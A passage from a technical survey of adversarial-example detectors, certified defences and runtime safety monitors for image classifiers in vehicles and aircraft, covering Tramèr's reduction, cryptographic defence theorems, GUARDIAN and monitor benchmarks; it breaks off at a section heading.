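The formula may overestimate failures, because it can count one image under two kinds of failure. It holds only if the bypass rate comes from the worst possible attack. An AUC alone isn't enough to apply it.

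### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported figures implied a classifier more robust than the best one known at the time, usually by a wide margin. The table shows seven of the 14, including detectors by Miller, Roth and Jha and their colleagues, all from 2019. Only the last two did not exceed the record.

| Detector | Images | Budget ε | Implied minimum accuracy with detection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
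| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | 0.5 in L∞ | 98% | 94% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 in L2 | 43% | 36% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 in L2 | 67% | 54% |
| Lee and colleagues (Mahalanobis) | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 in L∞ | 81% | 59% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 in L2 | 75% | 30% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 in L∞ | 66% | 79% |
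| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | 2/255 in L∞ | 30% | 55% |

If the figures for the detector by Miller and colleagues held against every attack, one could use it to build a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. None of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. Other margins are small. A detector by Yu and colleagues, for example, reached 7% against a record of 5%.

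Most of these papers report tests against fixed attacks only, but Tramèr treats their results as estimates of the worst case. This is harsh on *Feature Squeezing*, which claims only to detect fixed attacks. For such papers, the check shows that a safety engineer cannot use the measurements as worst-case figures, but it doesn't prove that the measurements were wrong.

The check can also reveal a weak adaptive test. Raghuram and colleagues (2021) attacked their own detector and, on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 4.0, reported a false-positive rate of up to 20%, a bypass rate of up to 19% and a classifier error of 5%. The minimum is then 100 − (20 + 19 + 5) = 56%, compared with 10% for the best classifier at a distance of 2.0. On MNIST, they allowed an L2 distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget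 can often turn a 3 into a real 8, which no detector could recognise as altered. The reported bypass rate of 5% or less therefore suggests that the attack was poor.

Passing the check is much weaker evidence than failing it, because a detector passes if its reported accuracy is low enough to be unsurprising, even if its true accuracy is lower.

### The verifier and the best current classifiers

The strongest adaptive results in 2026 come from the verifier of Vashagh and Razavi-Far, a second network that checks the classifier's label. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the system rejected 5.55% of unaltered pictures, one of the unfamiliar attacks bypassed it 57.5% of the time, and the classifier mislabelled 7.02% of unaltered pictures. These figures give

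100 − (5.55 + 57.5 + 7.02) ≈ 30%.

By Tramèr's theorem, one could turn the system into a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least about 30% against perturbations of up to 4/255. The calculation counts some failures twice, because the attacks started only from pictures the classifier had labelled correctly. Correcting for this raises the minimum to about 34%.

Either figure is plausible, since much better classifiers exist. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust classifiers from the RobustBench leaderboards with ordinary ones. The best classifier for CIFAR-10 has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255. Its robust accuracy at 4/255 must be at least as high, because the larger budget includes every change that the smaller one allows.

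The verifier's true figure may be below 30%, because each attack aimed for one chosen wrong label, while robust accuracy with detection requires the system to withstand all nine for each picture. For the L2 attack, the bypass rate was so high that the formula gives a negative number, which sets no minimum.

A classifier that never rejects an input can also be scored as a system with detection, and its score is its robust accuracy. At 8/255, the leading classifier therefore scores 75.28%, more than twice the minimum for the verifier. It is also slightly more accurate on unaltered pictures, at 93.6% compared with 92.98% for the classifier that the verifier checks. The comparison is uneven because the leading classifier is a far larger network, but it suggests that anyone considering a detector should first find out how well a robust classifier of the same size would do without one.

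The leader is well above the average. The next table gives averages for each of the four leaderboards that Bunzel studied. Its last column compares each robust classifier's accuracy on unaltered pictures with that of an ordinary classifier of the same or a similar design. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes.

| Images and budget | Robust classifiers | Accuracy, unaltered | Robust accuracy | Difference from ordinary classifier |
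| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 in L∞ | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 in L2 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 in L∞ | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 in L∞ | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

Making a classifier robust still reduces its accuracy on unaltered pictures. The most robust classifier for CIFAR-10 misclassifies 6.4% of them, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary classifier. In a car, ordinary scenes are far more common than attacks, so making almost 13 times as many errors on them would be a serious drawback.

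*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) reports a robust accuracy of 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a network that makes random choices as it runs. The best earlier figure for a randomised defence under the same kind of attack was 71.29%. The new figure is slightly higher than 75.28% but doesn't clearly beat it, because the attack has to average over the network's random choices and so differs from the standard leaderboard attack. Tramèr warns that randomised defences are notoriously hard to test.

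Despite progress since 2022, classifiers have still not reached the robustness implied by the older detectors' results. The figures of Lee and colleagues imply a robust accuracy of 81% at a perturbation budget of 10/255, while the leading classifier has 75.28% at the smaller budget of 8/255.

### Where Tramèr's theorem stops

Tramèr's results do not rule out robust detection. If a robust classifier exists, so does a robust detector that handles perturbations twice as large. This gain seems to hold in practice, since detectors have mathematically proven accuracy within about two percentage points of classifiers facing perturbations half as large. The theorem also allows for a fast, robust detector where no fast, robust classifier exists, because the classifier it constructs from a detector is very slow.

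The proof also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The size of a patch, such as a sticker on a road sign, does not obey it. Suppose a patch of 10 × 10 pixels in the top left corner of a 224 × 224 image changes the image from x to x′, and another in the bottom right corner changes x′ to x″. Each patch has a size of 100 pixels, so the triangle inequality would limit the size of the change from x to x″ to 200. But the smallest rectangle that covers both patches is the whole image, with 50,176 pixels. A detector that catches every patch up to a certain size therefore does not necessarily yield a classifier that withstands patches of half that size.

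The theorem applies to systems that evaluate each input separately. It does not cover batch tests, detectors that store earlier queries, or monitors that also use a laser sensor, because these have information that the altered image does not contain.

Finally, robust error counts every adversarial example within the perturbation budget, even those no attacker could find. In a real system, it matters how much computing power the attacker has and how much the defender can use to produce an answer.

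### Attackers and defenders with limited computing power

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, studied this case using ideas from cryptography. In their model, the defender trains a classifier and shows it to the attacker. The attacker sends back one or more inputs of any kind, with no limit on how far they differ from natural ones. The defender then responds in one of two ways:

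- In defence by detection, the defender has to flag the inputs whenever the published classifier mislabels too many of them.
- In defence by mitigation, the defender may compute new labels, and has to flag the inputs whenever too many of the new labels are wrong.

Gluch and Goldwasser proved that a classification task allows defence by detection exactly when it allows defence by mitigation. In both cases, the defender must rarely flag natural inputs. A defender who can detect attacks can also mitigate them by returning the published classifier's labels together with the flag. A defender who can mitigate attacks can detect them by computing new labels and flagging the inputs if these labels differ too much from the published ones. This works because each input has only one correct label, so a correct new label must differ from a wrong published one.

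Unlike Tramèr's constructions, these constructions add hardly any computing time. One reason is that a mitigating defender can still refuse to label an altered input, while Tramèr's classifier has to label every one. The second half of the proof resembles the design of the verifier.

The argument fails if an input has many correct answers. Two good summaries of an article may have almost no sentences in common, so a difference between them does not indicate an error. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed an artificial task of this type where mitigation is possible but detection is not, assuming that certain encryption and signature methods are secure. This problem does not affect a vision monitor that checks labels such as "pedestrian".

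In a revision of October 2026, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss asked which tasks allow a defence at all. They measure the size of an attacker or defender by the number of logic gates in its circuit, and they define two possible outcomes:

- A transferable attack produces inputs that every defender below a certain size often mislabels, and flags about as often as natural inputs.
- An adversarial defence publishes an accurate classifier and a rule for flagging inputs. Against every attacker below a certain size, either the classifier labels most of the attacker's inputs correctly, or the rule flags them at a different rate from natural inputs.

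They proved that every binary classification task that a small enough circuit can learn has at least one of the two. The winning party needs a circuit whose size is roughly the square of its opponents'. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, a party with 10¹² gates could beat every opponent with up to about a million gates.

The proof treats the problem as a game between small attackers and small defenders. Suppose there are only two attackers and two defenders, and each defender stops a different attacker. Whichever defender is on duty, the other attacker gets through. A defender who chooses between the two strategies at random stops either attacker half the time. The general proof has the same structure:

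1. Each pairing of an attacker and a defender gets a score, which rises with the defender's accuracy on the attacker's inputs and with its ability to tell them from natural ones.
2. By a classic theorem of game theory, the game has a definite value if both sides may choose their strategies at random.
3. Each side can get close to that value by mixing a limited number of small circuits. Combining them into one circuit squares the size, apart from logarithmic factors.
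4. If the value is low, the attacker's mixture fools every small defender, which makes it a transferable attack.
5. If the value is high, the defender's mixture becomes the basis of an adversarial defence. The rule secretly tosses a coin and then flags an input either when the mixture flags it or when the mixture's label differs from the published classifier's.

In one artificial task, a natural input consists of a public encryption key, a bit and an encrypted copy of the same bit, and the correct label is the bit that was encrypted. A classifier can label natural inputs correctly by reading the unencrypted bit. An attacker then sends inputs in which the unencrypted bit is random. Without the secret key, no defender can tell whether the two bits match, so it guesses wrong about half the time and has no reason to flag any input. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss also show how to attach such a component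 to any learning task without changing the labels of natural inputs. Therefore, if public-key encryption is secure, no theorem can promise a defence for every task.

Photographs of roads contain no encrypted labels, and the proof doesn't show which outcome applies to them. Even the favourable outcome may be too weak for a safety monitor. Take a task that a small circuit learns to within an error of 1%, with a 99% chance of success. For one choice of the constants in the theorem, there is either

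- an attack whose inputs every small defender mislabels at least 10% of the time, and flags at a rate within 10 percentage points of its rate for natural inputs, or
- a defence that, against each small attacker, either keeps the classifier's error below 34% or flags the attacker's inputs at a rate that differs by at least half a percentage point from the rate for natural ones.

A rule that flagged 30% of natural inputs and 31% of altered ones would meet the second condition. An operator could notice the difference over many inputs, but the rule would not help them decide whether to trust a single frame. The definition of an adversarial defence also sets no limit on false alarms.

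### Abstaining on arbitrary inputs

An earlier theorem bounds errors and false alarms together, even when the attacker has unlimited computing power. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that may abstain, or decline to label some inputs. The learner first trains a classifier on n labelled natural inputs. An attacker who knows everything about the classifier then takes n new natural inputs and replaces as many as it likes with any inputs it chooses. The learner sees the whole unlabelled batch before deciding which inputs to label.

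The learner must see the batch before choosing its rule for abstaining. If the rule were fixed in advance, an attacker who found just one input that the rule accepts and the classifier mislabels could fill the batch with copies of it and raise the error rate to 100%. A learner who sees the batch can notice the cluster of copies.

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with a number line on which the correct label is positive inside an unknown interval and negative elsewhere. Suppose all the training points are negative. The interval must then lie in a gap between neighbouring training points, or beyond the outermost ones, but the learner doesn't know which. It abstains on every gap that contains more than k points from the batch and labels everything else negative. The interval lies in only one gap, so the learner makes at most k errors.

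Their algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to other families of classifiers:

1. It trains a classifier h that makes no errors on the training inputs.
2. It searches the same family for another classifier that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees with h on many of the batch inputs it still accepts.
3. It abstains on all inputs where the two disagree.
4. It repeats the last two steps until no classifier in the family disagrees with h on more than a chosen share of the batch.

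The correct labelling rule belongs to the family and agrees with h on the training inputs. If h still mislabelled too many accepted inputs, the search would find the correct rule, or another that disagrees with h at least as much, and the algorithm would continue. Rejectron never abstains on a training input, and new natural inputs come from the same source as the training inputs, so it seldom abstains on them.

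With a probability of at least 1 − δ, both the share of the batch that the learner mislabels and the share of the original natural inputs on which it would abstain are at most

√((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ).

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of classifiers is. It is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For intervals on a line, d is 2, because an interval cannot contain the outer two of three points and leave out the middle one. With δ = 5%, the limit is about 7.6% for n = 10,000 inputs and about 0.9% for a million.

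For flexible families, the formula gives a useful limit only with far more data. If d were a million, the limit would stay above 100% until n passed 50 million labelled training inputs and as many unlabelled ones in the batch. A better algorithm could not improve much on this, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some families the errors and abstentions must add up to at least a constant times √(d/n).

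The other assumptions are also hard to meet with a camera:

- The correct labelling rule must belong to the family and stay the same after training. If the best classifier in the family has an error rate of η, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions below the order of √η. At an error rate of 1%, that is on the order of 10%.
- The training program must always find the classifier with the fewest errors, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.
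- The training inputs and the unaltered part of the batch must be independent draws from one source, unlike consecutive frames of video.
- The learner must be able to wait for the batch, which a moving car cannot do.

The theorem also limits abstentions only on natural inputs, so the learner may abstain on every altered one. A car that used it would still need a safe response for when the learner abstains. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that reviewing a batch can be useful even after the decisions have been made. For example, an operator could run such a method overnight on recorded drives to find clusters of suspicious frames.

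Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, note that this approach did poorly with neural networks under strong attacks. They combined it with Tramèr's converse, again limiting the attacker to small perturbations. Their theoretical learner sees the batch, picks a classifier and rejects any input within a third of the attack budget of a boundary between classes. If some classifier in the family is right on every input under all changes up to a distance of 2ε, then seeing the batch without rejecting anything protects against a budget of ε, while doing both protects against 3ε. The learner may find no classifier that satisfies its conditions, and the guarantee then doesn't apply.

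A practical version of their method reached 73.9% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, when the best classifier without rejection at the time had 66.6%. The leading classifier now reaches 75.28% at the same budget without rejecting any images or seeing them in advance, although the 73.9% and 75.28% figures come from different attacks.

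## Detectors with certified guarantees

The leading classifier's robust accuracy of 75.28% comes from running attacks on it, so a better attack could lower the figure. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show that a strong attack can miss images that fool a network. They ran an iterative attack on a small network's classification of a handwritten 8, with 200 steps, ten random starts and a budget of 0.1. The network still labelled the worst image the attack found as an 8, but an exhaustive search within the same budget found an image that the network labelled as a 2.

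A certified guarantee replaces the search for a successful attack with a proof that, on a given input, no change within the budget produces a wrong answer that the detector accepts. Computing the exact worst case can take exponential time, so most methods compute a bound that may overestimate the worst case but never underestimates it.

### Interval bounds through one layer

Interval bound propagation tracks the lowest and highest value that each number in the network could take. Suppose a layer computes Wz + b, and each input has a range with centre μ and half-width r. The output ranges then have

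- centre Wμ + b
- half-width |W|r, where |W| is W with every weight made positive.

Take an image with two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3, and a network with a single layer that computes two scores:

- dog = 2x₁ + x₂ = 1.5
- cat = x₁ + 2x₂ = 1.2

With an L∞ budget of 0.1, each score can change by up to 0.3. The dog score then lies between 1.2 and 1.8 and the cat score between 0.9 and 1.5. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove that the label stays "dog". But the overlap requires a low x₁ for the dog score and a high x₁ for the cat score, which cannot happen in one image. The difference between the scores is x₁ − x₂, which is 0.3 and can change by at most 0.2. It therefore stays at or above 0.1, and every image within the budget gets the label "dog". Gowal and colleagues bound the score differences directly in this way in the last layer of their networks.

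In a deeper network, the ranges from one layer become the inputs to the next. The method treats the values in each layer as if they varied independently, so the computed ranges can grow much wider than the true ranges. A failed proof therefore doesn't mean that an adversarial example exists. But the method is fast, taking about as much computation as running the network twice.

### Adding an option to reject

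With a budget of 0.2, the two-pixel image does have an adversarial example. At x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.5, the dog score is 1.3 and the cat score is 1.4. The system can still be safe if the network has a third output, "reject", with a score of 1.1 + x₂. For the original image this score is 1.4, so "dog" still has the highest score. For the altered image it is 1.6, so the system rejects the image.

A proof has to show that "cat" never has the highest score anywhere within the budget. Two differences matter:

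- dog − cat = x₁ − x₂, which lies between −0.1 and 0.7
- reject − cat = 1.1 − x₁ − x₂, which lies between −0.2 and 0.6

Either difference can be negative, but their average is 0.55 − x₂. Since x₂ is at most 0.5, the average is at least 0.05, so at least one difference is always positive. Every image within the budget is therefore labelled "dog" or rejected.

Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, use weighted averages of this kind to verify networks with several reject outputs. Using several reject outputs instead of one raised the share of CIFAR-10 pictures with a proof by more than five percentage points, but the networks lost ordinary accuracy. One deep network, trained for a budget of 8/255, failed to label 56% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

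### Rejecting whatever the system cannot certify

A certified classifier can also serve as a detector, even if it has no reject output. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) describes a detector that accepts an image only if every image within ε of it provably gets the same label. Suppose an attacker changes a correctly labelled picture of a dog by at most ε, so that the classifier returns "cat". The original picture is within ε of the altered one but has a different label, so no valid proof can exist and the detector rejects the altered picture, whatever method the attacker used.

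The detector also rejects good inputs, either because they lie near a boundary between classes or because the bounds are too loose to show that they don't. Wong and Kolter trained an MNIST network to be easy to certify at a budget of 0.1. It mislabelled 1.80% of unaltered digits, and 5.82% were either mislabelled or lacked a proof. The detector's false-positive rate would therefore be between 4.0% and 5.8%. On Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing pictures, the same calculation gives between 12.8% and 34.5%. The method could not certify the correct label of any image in either set for networks with ordinary training, so the detector would reject every image that those networks label correctly.

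A system can reject fewer good inputs by certifying only a distance of ε/2, as in Tramèr's construction of a detector from a robust classifier. But unlike the full check, this weaker check gives no guarantee when the system would have rejected the original image.

Tramèr also compared a certified CIFAR-10 detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021) with a certified classifier by Huan Zhang and colleagues (2020), evaluating the detector at twice the classifier's perturbation budget.

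| Detector's budget | Certified accuracy with detection | Classifier's budget | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8/255 | 37% | 4/255 | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 8/255 | 33% |

At the same budget of 8/255, the option to reject raised certified accuracy, the share of pictures with a guarantee, only from 33% to 37%.

### Certified methods in 2025 and 2026

Those figures are several years old, and methods for training certified classifiers have since improved, often by combining proofs with attacks. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) train a network to match the answers of an adversarially trained one while keeping its interval bounds narrow. They note that adversarial training alone produces networks that are hard to certify, and that training on tight bounds alone reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

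*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that a different family, Lipschitz-based methods, clearly leads on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. These methods limit how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, an L2 change of size ε to the input moves the vector of scores by at most L·ε and changes the gap between any two scores by at most √2·L·ε.

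*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu et al., October 2026) uses this limit to build a detector. If "dog" scores at least as high as "cat" before the attack, "cat" can lead by at most √2·L·ε afterwards. A detector that rejects every image whose top score leads by no more than this amount therefore catches every successful attack within the budget.

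The number of good inputs the detector rejects depends on the budget. The next table gives results on CIFAR-10 for SortNet, a network designed to have L = 1. The detector rejects an image if SortNet cannot certify the image's label out to a distance of ε.

| L2 budget | Average change per value, if spread evenly | Unaltered pictures rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.5 steps of 255 | 22% |
| 0.3 | 1.4 steps | 59% |
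| 0.5 | 2.3 steps | 86% |
| 1.0 | 4.6 steps | 100% |

Zhang and colleagues report lower rejection rates for their own fully certified rule, such as 31.5% at a budget of 0.3. But by their formulas the two rules appear to be the same test, and they don't explain why theirs rejects about half as many pictures. It is safer to plan with the higher figures. To cover every change allowed by an L∞ limit of 8/255, an L2 guarantee would need a budget of 1.74, and this detector already rejects everything at 1.0.

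Ordinary networks have no useful known value of L, so Zhang and colleagues estimate one for each image. Their simpler detector runs a ten-step search for a nearby image with a different label and calculates L from the result. With this estimate, most of the terms in their rule cancel, and the detector rejects the image if the search finds a different label within ε. The detector is in effect an attack run by the defender, and it can fail to find a nearby image with a different label even when one exists, as the attack on the handwritten 8 did.

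On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 0.1, this detector caught every adversarial example from a fixed iterative attack but also rejected 29.5% of unaltered pictures. At 0.5, it rejected 92.7% of them. Making the classifier more robust through adversarial training cut that to 29.8%, with a detection rate of 98.4%. On ImageNet photographs at 0.1, the detection rate was 97.4% or 99.5% against fixed attacks, depending on the network, but 87.4% against an adaptive one. The detector took about 0.19 seconds per ImageNet photograph on an Nvidia V100 processor, and in that time a camera taking 30 frames a second would deliver nearly six more.

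Zhang and colleagues also report that 76.4% of the adversarial examples in the CIFAR-10 test at 0.1 were both rejected and certified. Checking this certificate requires the original image, which a running system doesn't have. An operator therefore can't use the percentage to find out whether a proof covers the current frame.

*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − τ, either the classifier abstains on an adversarial example or the perturbation is larger than a calculated minimum. The theorem assumes that the attacker started from a training image, so it does not directly cover a new scene in front of a car.

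### GUARDIAN

A vehicle needs a safe action more than it needs a verdict on an image. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, a paper from February, use network verification during operation to choose one. Their main example is an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a camera image, and a controller steers according to that estimate. At each time step, GUARDIAN does the following:

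1. It assumes that the received image differs from the true one by at most ε per value, so the true image lies in a known box around the received one.
2. It computes bounds on the network's estimate over the whole box, using CROWN, a verification method that bounds the output with linear functions of the input.
3. It widens these bounds by the largest error that the network makes without an attack. The true position and heading must lie within the result.
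4. It checks the planned steering command against every state within the bounds and every allowed disturbance. If the aircraft could still be kept on the runway in all these cases, the command goes ahead.
5. Otherwise, it replaces the command with the one that has the best worst case.

GUARDIAN decides whether a state is safe using a function V, calculated in advance by Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis. This method treats control as a game in which disturbances push the aircraft towards the edge and the steering pushes back. V is zero or higher in states from which the steering can always keep the aircraft safe despite the disturbances.

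Sometimes no command is safe for every state within the bounds. Suppose the runway extends 10 metres either side of its centreline, and the bounds place the aircraft between 7 and 11 metres to the left. Some of those positions are already off the runway, but a hard right turn is the best command for all of them, including the true one. If the aircraft was in a safe state before, that turn keeps it in one. The argument fails if the bounds stretch from one edge to the other, because a hard right turn would steer the aircraft off the runway if it were at the right edge.

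The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The perturbation never exceeds ε.
- The network's error without an attack has a known limit.
- The model of the vehicle's motion is correct, and disturbances stay within known limits.
- The vehicle starts in a state from which it can stay safe.
- Near the edge of the safe region, the same direction of control helps for every state within the bounds.
- The bounds are narrow enough for this to apply, which the system has to check while running.

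The proof also covers only one control input, such as a rudder angle, although Rober and colleagues handled a vehicle with two inputs by treating each one separately.

All three test systems were simulations. In the taxiing test, a flight simulator supplied the images, the aircraft moved at 5 metres per second, and the attack budget was 0.021, or about 5/255. The attack steered the unprotected aircraft off the runway, while the aircraft with GUARDIAN stayed on it. Rober and colleagues also simulated 100,000 possible paths consistent with the bounds, and all stayed on the runway. Each step took about 0.032 seconds on a desktop processor, well within the 0.1 seconds available.

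The second system was a vehicle that estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. In 20 runs with each of two landmark layouts, GUARDIAN kept the vehicle inside the safe area every time, but a standard safety filter that treated the estimate as correct did not. When the landmarks left the position poorly determined in one direction, the verified bounds widened and GUARDIAN kept the vehicle further from the edge. Each step took about 0.004 seconds because the network was smaller.

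The third system, which moved along a line, was used to compare GUARDIAN with three existing filters that allow for measurement error. With an error of up to 0.1, two of these filters kept the system further from the edges of the safe area than GUARDIAN did, and the third let it leave the safe area. When the error could reach 0.2, GUARDIAN still kept the system safe, but one of the other filters could no longer find a solution.

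It is unclear how far the method will scale. The taxiing images had only 8 × 16 pixels, and a 224 × 224 image has 392 times as many. Computing V also becomes exponentially harder as the number of quantities describing the vehicle grows.

GUARDIAN does not need to detect attacks. As long as the assumptions hold, its bounds contain the true state whether or not the received image has been altered. An attacker gains nothing by making an altered image look natural, which is how adaptive attacks defeat most detectors. The drawback is that the filter may override a good command when nobody is attacking. Rejecting every uncertified image also avoids the need to detect attacks. This method rejects any image whose label could have resulted from a small change, including many unaltered images. But it leaves the vehicle without a label and in need of a fallback, while GUARDIAN supplies the next command.

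### Changes that the guarantees do not cover

Each guarantee applies to one network, one distance measure and one budget. Zhang and colleagues mention a sticker on a stop sign as a threat, but turning a patch of 10 × 10 pixels from black to white is an L2 change of about 17, far above the largest budget they tested. A change in lighting can also exceed a budget. If a scene becomes 10% brighter, a pixel value of 200 rises by 20 steps, two and a half times the L∞ budget of 8/255. Wong and Kolter point out that classifiers have also been fooled by rotated images and specially made glasses, which were not kept within any such limit.

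A certified label can also be wrong. The proof shows only that small changes to the input would not alter the label, so a network with no category for dogs could label a dog on the road "clear road" and still pass the check. GUARDIAN has a similar weakness because it assumes that the network's ordinary error stays within a limit. Engineers can measure that error on sample images, but snow on the runway might push it past the limit, and the bounds might then no longer contain the aircraft's true position.

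Engineers also cannot allow for these gaps by choosing a very large budget. With SortNet, raising the L2 budget from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the share of good pictures rejected from 22% to 86%, and a budget of 0.5 is still too small to cover one pixel changing from black to white.

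## Benchmarks of runtime monitors on perception systems

Designers of runtime monitors for vehicles and aircraft mostly aim to catch failures that no certified guarantee covers, such as those caused by snow, glare or an object missing from the training data. Researchers test these monitors on faulty or unusual images and count how many of the perception system's errors the monitor catches and how many good outputs it rejects. Few of the tests include an attacker who knows about the monitor.

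Dario and colleagues sort monitors by what they measure:

- Design-range monitors check whether the system is working under the conditions it was built for, which engineers call its operational design domain. In their landing system, this monitor reads the aircraft's position and attitude, and rejects an image if, for example, the aircraft is more than 3 nautical miles out or rolling by more than 10 degrees.
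- Out-of-distribution monitors check whether the input resembles the training data, for example in brightness.
- Out-of-model-scope monitors look for abnormal values inside the network or in its output.

A perturbation of a few brightness steps doesn't change the aircraft's position and barely changes the brightness of the image, so only a monitor that uses the network's internal features or its output has much chance of detecting one. Dario and colleagues call this type an out-of-model-scope monitor and assign adversarial examples to it. The names are not standard. Many published "out-of-distribution detectors" read the network's internal features, so Dario and colleagues count them as out-of-model-scope monitors.

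### A monitor built from activation ranges

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, describe a monitor that records the range of values each neuron normally takes. It works as follows:

1. Run the trained network on its training images and record the values in a chosen layer, usually one near the output. Keep only the images that the network labels correctly.
2. Sort the recorded values by class and, within each class, group similar ones into clusters.
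3. For each cluster, store the lowest and highest value of every neuron. These ranges form a box.
4. At run time, let the network label the new image and read the same layer. Accept the label if the values fall inside any box for that class, and otherwise reject it.

In a small example, the layer has two neurons. Four training inputs of class A give the values (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48), so the box for A runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. The box for class B runs from 0 to 0.04 and from 0.27 to 0.39. If the network assigns label A to a new input and the layer outputs (0.45, 0.47), the monitor accepts the label. It rejects label A for (0.45, 0.35), where the second neuron is out of range, and for (0.02, 0.30), which lies only in the box for B.

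The monitor never rejects an image that was used to build its boxes. An engineer can widen the boxes to reduce false alarms. In one MNIST test, widening them by 9% eliminated all false alarms but somewhat reduced detection. The monitor detects more when it checks several layers and accepts an image only if it passes at every one. The check takes less than a millisecond per image on a laptop.

The monitor is simple because it checks each neuron separately, but this means that the point (0.31, 0.51) lies inside the box for A even though no training input came close to that combination. One network tested by Henzinger and colleagues has 84 neurons in its last hidden layer, so a box there has 2⁸⁴ corners, or about 2 × 10²⁵, and 60,000 training images can reach almost none of them. They also tried a tighter shape that limits pairs of neurons, but on MNIST it took 121 seconds instead of 2 and did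 worse than plain boxes in four layers.

The experiments tested only new classes, by training a network on some of the classes in a dataset and then showing it the others. An attacker who knows about the boxes can evade the monitor more easily than an input from a new class would, because the attacker can aim for any point inside a box for the wrong label. One attack that defeated many detectors aims for such a point by matching an image's internal features to those of a natural image from another class.

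### Three monitors on 79 test sets

*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) tested the box monitor much more broadly, along with two others. A reconstruction monitor tries to redraw each input as a typical member of a known class and rejects inputs it redraws badly. ODIN rescales the classifier's confidence and rejects labels whose rescaled confidence is below a threshold. The 79 test sets came from CIFAR-10 and German and Belgian traffic signs. They included new classes, noise, images from broken sensors, changes such as snow and fog, and the single-step attack.

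The main score was the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP and FN are the numbers of unusual images that the monitor rejects and accepts, and FP and TN are the same for ordinary images. A perfect monitor scores 1, guessing scores 0, and a monitor that is always wrong scores −1.

| Test | Reconstruction | Activation boxes | ODIN |
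| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German signs, with Belgian signs as new classes | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10, with German signs as new classes | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| German signs, heavy snow | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| German signs, heavy fog | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, heavy fog | 0.47 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| German signs, single-step attack | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10, single-step attack | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.06 |

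The reconstruction monitor detected heavy snow on traffic signs well, but it did worse than guessing with heavy fog on the same signs. None of the three monitors was reliably better than the others, and Ferreira and colleagues concluded that they were no more accurate than a random monitor.

The reported columns for miss rate and false-positive rate may be swapped. For ODIN on CIFAR-10, the reported miss rate is 81% under rotation, snow and fog alike, while the reported false-positive rate varies between 8% and 32%. The false-positive rate is measured on unaltered images, so it should be the one that stays constant. Swapping the columns would not change the MCC.

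On ordinary images, every monitor made the system worse. The traffic-sign classifier scored 0.96 against the correct labels on its own, but only 0.50 to 0.64 when a monitor cancelled the labels it flagged as unreliable. On CIFAR-10, the score fell from 0.74 to between 0.53 and 0.64. The monitors were also slow, taking 0.025 to 0.222 seconds per image on a laptop processor. Only ODIN would have been fast enough for 30 frames a second.

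These results may be somewhat pessimistic. The classifier was an old design with about 100,000 parameters, and Ferreira and colleagues set the thresholds without any examples of unusual images. They considered this more realistic, since nobody knows in advance what a car will encounter, but it greatly reduced the monitors' performance.

### Scoring monitors on errors

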